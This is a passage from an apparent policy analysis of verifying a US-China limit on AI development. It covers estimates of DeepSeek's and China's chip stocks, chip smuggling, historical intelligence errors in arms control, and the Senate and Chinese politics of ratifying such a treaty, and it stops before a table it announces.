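In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood the Chinese developer DeepSeek to have about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The United States had barred their sale to China since 2022, and Wang said this was why DeepSeek couldn't talk about them. He offered no document or named source in the interview. His explanation for DeepSeek's silence was plausible, but the silence couldn't show whether he was right, because a company with no banned chips would also say nothing about them.

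DeepSeek had reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. Those chips could have handled the reported run without any hidden ones. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights to process each token, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, that takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, well within an H800's capacity. But the calculation relies on DeepSeek's own figures and covers only one run, so the company could have trained V3 as it said and still owned thousands of other chips.

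Later that month SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, but that only about 10,000 of them were H100s. If this estimate, also an outsider's, is right, Wang was roughly correct about the total but overstated the number of banned chips by a factor of five.

Wang's claim is easier to test than Team B's suggestion about submarines, because it names a quantity and a type of chip. Inspectors could count the chips in DeepSeek's data centres, check their serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records, and compare the sites' electricity use with the number of chips they found. A count of 10,000 H100s, with no unexplained power use and no trace of other sites, would be strong evidence against a figure of 50,000. Someone could still reply that DeepSeek kept the other 40,000 in an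 undiscovered building, but they would need evidence of it, such as a purchase, a power connection or a witness.

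## Confidence in national intelligence

Whether a government joins an agreement depends on how likely it thinks it is to detect cheating, and it bases that estimate mostly on what its intelligence services tell it. Suppose a service reports an 80 per cent chance of catching a violation in time. The country's leader remembers the service's past mistakes, and so gives equal weight to the report and to their own assumption of 20 per cent. The leader then estimates the chance at (0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 20), or 50 per cent.

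The more trusting government in the first worked example needed at least 60 per cent, so it would join if it used its intelligence service's figure but refuse if it used its leader's. If better sensors raised the service's figure to 90 per cent, the leader's would rise only to 55, which is still too low. But if the leader gave the service's figure two-thirds weight instead of half, the leader's figure would reach 60 without any new sensors. A leader can also trust a service too much and sign an agreement that its monitors can't police.

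### The missile gap and the Iraq estimate

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. American intelligence could monitor Soviet test flights, so it knew roughly how well the missiles worked, but it had little evidence of how many the Soviet Union was deploying. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a February 1961 draft briefing by Sherman Kent, who ran the agency's estimates board. Kent admitted that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but did so because they saw the missile as the one threat for which the United States had no answer.

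In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, US analysts thought it could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy expected 50 missiles, while the Air Force expected 200. In September 1961 analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still somewhat high according to a CIA history.

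The analysts had assumed that there were missiles they were failing to see. This was reasonable at first, because they couldn't monitor most of the possible sites. But in April 1960 an official working group concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site, and the forecast remained much the same until after that year's presidential election. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that aerial and satellite photography eventually provided a better count. According to the new estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. The head of Air Force intelligence still put the number at about 50, citing the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as one reason. Team B also inferred weapons partly from intentions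 fifteen years later.

American intelligence agencies made a more damaging overestimate in October 2002. They judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies estimated that Iraq had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly 500. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no such stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

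### What intelligence missed

Once satellites had corrected the overestimate known as the missile gap, American analysts could count Soviet launchers quite accurately. An estimate published by the State Department put the number at 205 to 235 in mid-1964 and forecast 250 to 350 for mid-1965. Analysts were much worse at judging how far the build-up would go. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said publicly that there was no indication the Soviet Union wanted a strategic force as large as America's. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missile launchers in service or under construction, while the United States had 1,054. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had published in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union built, and found that the Soviet total had usually exceeded even the high end of the forecasts. His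 comparison began after the missile gap, so it left out the largest overestimate.

This error matters less for verification because analysts made it when guessing what Moscow would build next. The satellites could see the silos, and under a treaty that fixed the number of launchers, monitors would only have to count them.

Western monitoring failed to reveal the scale of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme for well over a decade. After signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded the programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. Western governments did not grasp the programme's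 scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

Iraq hid a nuclear programme from foreign intelligence and international inspectors. Before the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and reported nothing missing. When the air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the campaign. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly by a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then largely abandoned, so few analysts were looking for it.

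Both hidden programmes used buildings that looked much like ordinary laboratories and factories. A forbidden training run could likewise take place in a data centre that looks like any other from outside.

### How past errors affect later agreements

When intelligence services miss a violation, governments often respond by demanding more access. The clearest case is the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA designed in direct response to what it had missed in Iraq and adopted in 1997. Under the protocol, states provide more information about their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit undeclared locations. Well over a hundred states have brought it into force.

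Governments can conclude that giving inspectors more access would be useless. The United States did so in 2001 when it rejected the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, nine years after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme. A past failure to detect cheating may therefore persuade some officials that inspectors need more powers and others that no state should sign the agreement.

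False alarms make an intelligence service less believable when it later makes a true accusation. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is cheating. If it believes American intelligence would accuse 80 per cent of cheaters and 10 per cent of honest states, an accusation should raise its estimate to 67 per cent. If it believes American intelligence would accuse the same share of cheaters but 40 per cent of honest states, its estimate should rise only to 33 per cent. The ally might reasonably refuse to impose sanctions when the odds are that low. A rival that expects this has less to fear from exposure, even if the monitors are very good at finding violations.

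In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria had accepted the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, and British intelligence thought it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Prime Minister David Cameron asked Parliament to support military action in principle. He acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost by 13 votes. The mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was one reason for the defeat, but many members of Parliament also feared another long war. Even so, within weeks the United States and Russia had pressed Syria to surrender its declared chemical weapons.

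Allies can also be reluctant when the evidence is good. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four cases of cheating, including the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. Nobody could deny that the radar existed, but America's allies doubted that the violation was serious, and better intelligence would not have settled that disagreement.

An intelligence service that lowers its standard for reporting suspected violations, without better evidence, will miss fewer real violations but accuse more honest states. The 2005 commission found that underestimating Iraq's weapons programs before 1991 had made analysts readier to assume in 2002 that it was hiding weapons.

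### Estimates of Chinese chip production

Nobody outside China has a confirmed total for Chinese AI compute, but the estimates can be compared with one another. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would be able to make just 200,000 AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell its own chips in China, told the government that Huawei would sell 1 million, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026). Each figure suited the policy of whoever gave it, although Kessler also warned against a false sense of security.

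Independent estimates fell between Kessler's forecast and Nvidia's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites sources familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. For his own pessimistic scenario, he doubled the upper figure to 800,000, which he described as more than most analysts expected. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000. If Epoch is right, Kessler's forecast was too low by a factor of four and Nvidia's was too high by a quarter.

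Differences in method explain some of the spread in the estimates. SemiAnalysis starts with Chinese factory capacity and a stockpile of dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for Huawei. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because Huawei lacked high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI bases its 2026 forecast of 1.5 million chips on the supply of that memory, including smuggled and stockpiled parts. Misjudging the hidden memory stock will therefore make the chip estimate wrong. Some of the figures may also cover different chips, since one official might count only those made entirely in China and another all those Huawei assembled.

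The dispute matters a great deal for an AI limit, but less for comparing the two countries. McGuire calculates that even 800,000 Huawei chips would have supplied only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year. But monitors who track chips need a reliable count to start from. If China declared that Huawei had made 500,000 chips in 2025, someone who believed Kessler's figure would see no sign of hidden chips, while someone who believed Nvidia's would think half were missing. Those missing chips could fill a hundred of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart warned about.

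### Smuggled chips and total compute

Estimates of smuggling are less certain still. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected that China could smuggle in thousands or tens of thousands of AI chips a year if it tried, assuming the budget for American enforcement stayed roughly the same (CNAS, 2023). By June 2025 its researchers thought that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000, well above the earlier range (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025).

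CNAS (2025) used several methods, including counting advertisements for banned chips. It found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Sellers can exaggerate, and different sellers may advertise the same chips, so the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the estimate to 2025. Its median for that year rose from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single criminal case, in which prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) blended two estimates, one based on chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other on the number of dealers in China and the amounts they sold. The table gives the results in H100-equivalents,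 the number of H100s with the same peak computing power, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (based on CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

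The medians are fairly close, but this is only modestly reassuring because the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based much of its dealer model on CNAS's work. The largest uncertainty is the proportion of smuggling that journalists and investigators have discovered, which is itself a detection probability. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 375,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of the smuggling, and 3 million if they had found 10 per cent. Epoch considers roughly that range, with a median of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its totals are lower than simple division would give because it also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

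American officials have given a mixed account of what they know about chip smuggling to China. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress in February 2026 that smuggling was under way. A member of Congress said at the same hearing that the department had only 11 officers checking end users abroad. In November the White House economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said that controls would tighten if Washington confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The government may have been confident about smuggling in general but not about the most advanced chips.

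Visiting inspectors can be deceived. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist, testified to the House science committee about smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and put the copies on other machines. Inspectors who check serial numbers against sales records, as they might at DeepSeek, would therefore also need to confirm that the chips behind the labels are genuine.

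ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes about 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and just over 1 million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models need, also came to roughly 2.8 million. ChinaTalk found this encouraging but claimed confidence only to within a factor of ten. The rented chips are the least certain part, and a treaty would have to specify which country's limit they counted towards.

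Even legal chip exports are hard to track. The United States licensed the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but it is unclear how many arrived, according to the Bulgarian report *САЩ са дали на Китай близо 900 000 чипа на Nvidia*. Nvidia said it had since stopped supplying its H200 chip to China.

### What observers misjudged about DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly 600 billion dollars. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Investors and many American commentators had overlooked DeepSeek's progress, although much of the evidence for it was already public. In December, the company had published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report. Spying would have added little to what DeepSeek had published. No known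 declassified assessment shows whether American intelligence had expected the company's progress.

Many people then mistook the reported cost of V3 for DeepSeek's whole budget and underestimated the company's resources. The widely quoted figure of about 5.6 million dollars in DeepSeek's report covered only the chip time for the final training, and excluded earlier research and experiments. Wang had probably overestimated the company's stock of banned chips.

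In answers to investors that later leaked, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, equated one Nvidia Blackwell chip with about four of Huawei's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates a ratio of roughly three for Huawei's 910C and 4.5 to 5.1 for its newer 950 series, so his figure is plausible. That supports his comparison of the chips but doesn't establish how many DeepSeek owns, which is what a monitor would most need to know.

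### States that depend on others' intelligence

Most governments can't monitor Chinese or American AI projects on their own. If they rely on an ally, they must judge both how good the ally's intelligence is and whether the ally has a reason to slant it. Even the United States has had this problem. Much of its 2002 case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had invented the story. He was a source for German intelligence, and American officials could not question him properly until after the invasion.

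An international body can give smaller states evidence that doesn't pass through an ally. The organisation set up to monitor the comprehensive nuclear test ban runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors and shares the data with every signatory. Powerful states may prefer to keep their advantage in intelligence. In 1978 France proposed an international agency with its own monitoring satellites, but both superpowers opposed it.

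International inspectors don't always agree. Koch and colleagues note that the last head of the UN's first inspection body in Iraq emphasised Iraqi violations, while the head of the IAEA emphasised Iraqi compliance. Their agencies covered different weapons, and Iraq had become more open about its nuclear work, so both could have been right. A government with no intelligence sources of its own would have found it hard to tell whether they were.

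Open sources are the remaining option, and large institutions use them too. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's public data to compare countries' computing power, but treated the Chinese figures as a minimum because they covered only verified systems. A small state could do the same at little cost, but its estimates would have the same gaps. Much of the evidence comes from American companies' accounts, American court cases and Western journalism, so a Chinese project that never dealt with an American supplier would be much harder to find this way.

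Some states without powerful intelligence services hold evidence that the great powers lack. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Malaysian officials could examine the shipping documents and visit the data centres that were supposed to receive the servers. If an agreement depended on their help, Malaysia would have a reason to ask for a share of the monitoring results in return.

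## Domestic hawks and ratification

People within a government have very different tolerances for undetected cheating, and some of them can stop an agreement that their leader has already signed. The formula so far uses a single tolerance for each government, as though one person made the decision.

### Whose standard counts

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in 1988 as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains simultaneously with a foreign government and with the people at home who could block the result. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would approve the country's "win-set". A deal can win approval in both countries only if their win-sets overlap.

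Suppose an American president would accept a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but the senator whose vote decides the matter wants at least 85 per cent. Ratification then requires 85 per cent. Suppose also that China's leader would allow enough access for 90 per cent detection, but his security service can block anything above 80. The two leaders could agree on any figure from 60 to 90 per cent, but no figure would satisfy both the senator and the security service.

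Putnam also saw that opposition at home can help a negotiator. A president who warns that the Senate will reject a weak treaty may get a stronger one, even if the warning exaggerates what the Senate wants. The other government has to guess whether the warning is exaggerated. It also has to allow for what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it can't win approval at home.

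### Rules that raise the American standard

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. If the chance of detecting cheating that each senator required rose in half-point steps, from 50.5 per cent for the first to 100 per cent for the last, a simple majority would depend on the 51st senator, who wants 75.5 per cent, and a two-thirds majority on the 67th, who wants 83.5 per cent. The two-thirds rule doesn't explain every defeat, though. The nuclear test ban treaty failed to win even a simple majority when the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, a vote Bower (2008) recalls as the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency.

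Senators also listen to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz judge the chiefs' backing necessary for a treaty but not always sufficient. The chiefs are often sceptical of arms control, although a president can appoint like-minded ones.

Congress also requires the executive branch to evaluate how well it could verify an agreement. Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau until January 2009, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that year that no other government published reports on whether other countries were keeping their arms control agreements. An official evaluation gives sceptical senators a list of weaknesses to quote. But the usual standard does not require perfect verification. The Reagan administration defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant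 violation in time to deny the cheater its benefit. A poor evaluation does not always prevent approval either. DeSutter points out that the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had seemed hard to verify throughout the negotiations.

A president could try to avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, though Congress might still have to pass laws to carry it out. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 also bars the executive from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or legislation. It is unclear whether a company's training run counts as an armament. If it doesn't, a president acting alone could agree to an AI limit, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

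### How coalitions settle what is sufficient

No law specifies how likely detection must be for verification to be good enough. In her history of the nuclear test ban debates, *The Politics of Verification* (1999), Nancy Gallagher treats this threshold as a product of political coalitions. A president who wants a treaty has to assemble supporters who may disagree about the rival and the evidence. Some would accept modest monitoring, while others would insist on strict inspections. Opponents can try to split this coalition by using a real technical problem to demand a standard that the stricter members find reasonable and the rival will refuse.

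The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify it until 1990. During the 1980s the Reagan administration said that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from its seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal. Many seismologists made a larger allowance for this difference than the officials who saw violations, and concluded that the Soviet Union was complying. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and two years later the Senate approved the treaty with new provisions for on-site measurement. The uncertainty was real, but a government that wanted the treaty could have proposed such an experiment much earlier.

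Opponents can also expose defects that supporters have missed. In May 1988 Senate leaders postponed debate on the INF Treaty because Soviet officials interpreted some inspection rights more narrowly than the Americans did. The two foreign ministers settled the differences within days, so the delay improved the treaty.

The INF Treaty banned the SS-23, a Soviet missile, but nobody noticed in time that it left unclear whether the Soviet Union still "possessed" missiles held by its allies. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s, and Washington learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria all had them. None of the three had joined the treaty, so whether the Soviet Union had broken it depended on who possessed the missiles. The administration of George H. W. Bush accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith, but according to The Foreign Service Journal this did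 not resolve the question of possession. American officials later found that each missile had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead. More inspectors could have found the missiles sooner but could not have settled who possessed them. An AI limit would raise the same question about the million or so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a hostile senator who insisted on a clear answer would improve the treaty.

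### The price of a dove's treaty

People often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader with a record of toughness can make peace more easily than one who has always favoured it. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can make the same agreement but must give up more to get it ratified. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

Their model begins with how much each politician values military strength. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its armed forces and its rival spends *m*<sub>F</sub>, a politician's satisfaction is

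(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *m*<sub>F</sub>)

The first part is what remains for civilian use, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for. Hawks have a higher *g*. If both countries now spend 10 per cent, a politician with a *g* of 0.4 would leave spending where it is, and one with a *g* of 0.625 would raise it to 15 per cent. A dove with a *g* of 0.225 would cut it to 5 per cent even if the rival cut nothing.

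That last case creates the dove's problem. The president knows whether the rival is likely to comply, but most senators don't. They learn little from the president's signature, because a dove might sign in either case and use the treaty as cover for cuts he or she wanted anyway. The president can solve this by winning the endorsement of a legislator who specialises in defence and has access to the same information. In the model, the endorsement persuades other senators even if they know the president secured it with a concession on another issue, as long as the legislator is hawkish enough to have refused the bargain if the treaty were unsafe.

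Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush easily won approval for theirs. Jimmy Carter came close to a deal on SALT II in return for higher defence spending, before a series of crises turned opinion against the Soviet Union. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Democrats have generally supported arms control more than Republicans have, so a Republican president could count on many of their votes as well as his own party's. That could explain much of why the Republicans won approval more easily, even if no senator inferred anything from the president's reputation.

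The model also allows for senators who gain politically by denying the other party's president a success. Kreps and colleagues point out that hawkishness and partisanship can have the same effect and may be impossible to tell apart. A senator who demands 85 per cent detection may fear Chinese cheating or may want the president to fail.

Carter and Obama offered their critics funding for weapons, not better verification. A president seeking an AI limit might similarly offer hawks more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports. Either could make China less willing to accept the agreement, because the concession that won over the last few senators would look like new evidence of American hostility.

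### Why a hawk may accept weaker verification

A hawkish president's signature can lower the detection probability that other people require. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China would cheat on an AI limit. The senator needs an 84 per cent chance of detection, using the earlier figures of 8 for the net gain and 100 for the loss from a missed violation. The senator also believes that a hawkish president, who has better information, would be 80 per cent likely to sign if China would comply but only 10 per cent likely if it would cheat. The hawk's signature should then reduce the senator's estimate of cheating to 11 per cent and the required detection probability to 28 per cent. If a dovish president would be 80 per cent likely to sign if China would comply and 60 per cent likely if it would cheat, the dove's signature should reduce the estimate only to 43 per cent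 and the required detection probability to 81 per cent.

The 2002 treaty that Bush signed with Russia fits this reasoning. It had no verification provisions of its own, and the Senate approved it by 95 votes to none. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and 26 senators voted against it. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because inspections under START I were still going on in 2002 and had ended by the time Obama signed New START.

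In a series of survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, found that hawks were better placed at home to begin reconciling with an enemy. But survey respondents' reactions to an imaginary president are only indirect evidence of how a senator would judge a monitoring system.

Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that a hawk's conciliatory gestures can meet with distrust abroad, which could cancel the hawk's advantage at home. Americans considering a foreign leader's gestures held a hawkish reputation against that leader, and making the gesture a greater sacrifice didn't help. A hawkish American president might therefore need less verification to satisfy the Senate but have to accept more of it to reassure Beijing.

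A hawk's advantage also depends on why people think he signed. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested Trump and Xi should win the Nobel peace prize if they reached an AI deal, which he thought could fit on one page. A senator who suspected that the president wanted the prize would treat his signature as much weaker evidence that the deal was sound. The advantage is also useless if the hawk won't sign. If a president personally needs 90 per cent detection, that becomes the American standard, even if he could easily persuade the Senate to accept less.

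### Who could block an agreement in Beijing

In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less than their leaders about foreign affairs, so they look to a leader's reputation for guidance. Where voters can't remove a leader, that reputation matters less, and a dove is free to follow his preferences. Party or military elites may still constrain him, but they are usually well informed and rely less on his reputation. In both of Goldfien's cases, an elected hawk made peace with an autocratic dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat.

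Sadat and Gorbachev both succeeded in making agreements, so their cases can't show how often doves in autocracies try and fail. Both also faced attacks at home. Islamists in the Egyptian army assassinated Sadat in 1981, and the heads of the Soviet defence ministry and the KGB took part in an attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991. The agreements were not the only motive for either attack, but an autocrat who alarms his own security services risks being overthrown or killed, even if he doesn't answer to voters.

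Very little evidence shows who in China could block an agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, so any serious objection would come earlier and in private. The armed forces and the Ministry of State Security would have obvious reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of data centres they use. No public record shows either of them, or any party body, vetoing an AI measure.

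Most of what outsiders know about the 2024 talks in Geneva comes from Americans. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese officials were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. Four people who attended gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally views any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

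R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* adds that Beijing sent Foreign Ministry diplomats without technical experts. This could mean that the military and security services refused to let their specialists take part. It could equally mean that the leadership didn't think the subject deserved experts, or that the Foreign Ministry routinely handles such talks.

Public commentary shows what Beijing's institutions are willing to have people read. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that before the September 2026 summit, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that in May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published a more cooperative essay on how China and the United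 States might coexist. Western analysts usually link this think tank to the Ministry of State Security. If they are right, the essay is slight evidence that the ministry doesn't oppose all cooperation on AI, though discussing coexistence is a much smaller step than letting inspectors into a data centre.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control. It says Chinese officials are sceptical of arms control, partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. If the whole leadership shares this scepticism, there may be no faction holding back a willing Xi, and concessions aimed at winning over Chinese hawks would not address the cause of China's reluctance.

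### American opposition to an AI treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators in 2026 and published a post titled "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because it would need Senate approval. He also said that no existing technology could confirm with confidence that China had stopped a forbidden project. Better verification technology might win over some senators, but it would not persuade those who oppose any treaty with China.

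NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes Harris as a China hawk who surprised people in July by saying that a treaty might have to be "on the table". He reasoned that the United States can't hold back dangerous models for testing if China uses the time to catch up, so it would need either an enforceable treaty or a campaign to disrupt Chinese AI development. Hawks who reach this conclusion could become the endorsers that Kreps and colleagues describe, although an analyst's support will move fewer votes than that of a senator on the Armed Services Committee.

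So far there are few signs of such endorsers in government. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center, a Washington research group, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. In September David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, contrasted AI with Cold War arms control, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Better verification could answer the second half of that objection, but not Trump's own objection, reported by Hindustan Times, that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes this would expect to lose by slowing down even if China complied perfectly.

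Some opponents of binding AI limits still support talks. R Street Institute, for example, supports a crisis channel and voluntary norms but warns against any enforceable limit, citing two treaties that it thinks rewarded defectors. The Soviet Union secretly violated the first, the Biological Weapons Convention, which supports the warning about verification. In the second case, Japan openly announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington naval treaty. Inspections could not have prevented this, and the other navies had notice, so the case is more relevant to how quickly a state could resume development after a rival withdrew. Dodge and Hochberg go further and oppose all AI arms control with China.

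These divisions don't follow party lines exactly. Semafor found supporters and critics of a US-China channel on AI in both parties, and quoted Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, who was open to the idea but wanted to see the details. A president might therefore gain some votes from the other party and lose some from their own.

The public seems to favour a slowdown more than officials do. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if this slowed its development. But that question didn't mention China, inspectors or the risk of missing a violation. New START shows how little general support can matter. Kreps and colleagues report that in a Pew survey just before the Senate voted in December 2010, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. A senator could oppose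 it without most voters noticing. Concern about AI may be stronger, in which case refusing a deal would also be politically risky.

The Harris brothers expect a disaster to change the politics. In their example, an AI incident cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, and Trump then deals directly with Xi. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, also thinks concrete steps might need "some accident or crisis", according to Hindustan Times. The Council on Foreign Relations points to 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But neither agreement required inspectors.

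In the formula, a disaster would raise *B*, the gain from an agreement. If it doubled the net gain for the senator who demanded 85 per cent detection, that senator's tolerance would rise from 15 to 30 per cent and the required detection probability would fall to 70 per cent. Monitors still couldn't promise that if, as Jeremie Harris believes, the technology isn't ready. If senators blamed China for the disaster, they would also expect more cheating and fear it more, so they might demand a higher detection probability than before.

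## The size of a state's lead in AI

A state that is well ahead in AI can tolerate slower detection of cheating than one that is level with its rival, because it still has the better systems while the rival catches up. It should therefore be able to accept weaker monitoring. But it also gives up more by slowing down, and may prefer no limit at all.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, so that China would need seven months at normal speed to match today's American systems. The two governments agree to slow down. The United States keeps its word and moves at 0.1 of normal speed, while China secretly moves at 0.5. China closes the gap by 0.4 months every month, so the lead lasts 7/0.4, or 17.5 months, whereas a two-month lead would last five months.

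If it takes nine months to detect the cheating and respond, the country that began seven months ahead can wait that long and still be 3.4 months ahead. The country that began two months ahead would fall behind after five months.

How long a lead lasts depends a good deal on how fast the rival advances in secret. The table shows how many months each lead would last if the leader moved at a tenth of normal speed.

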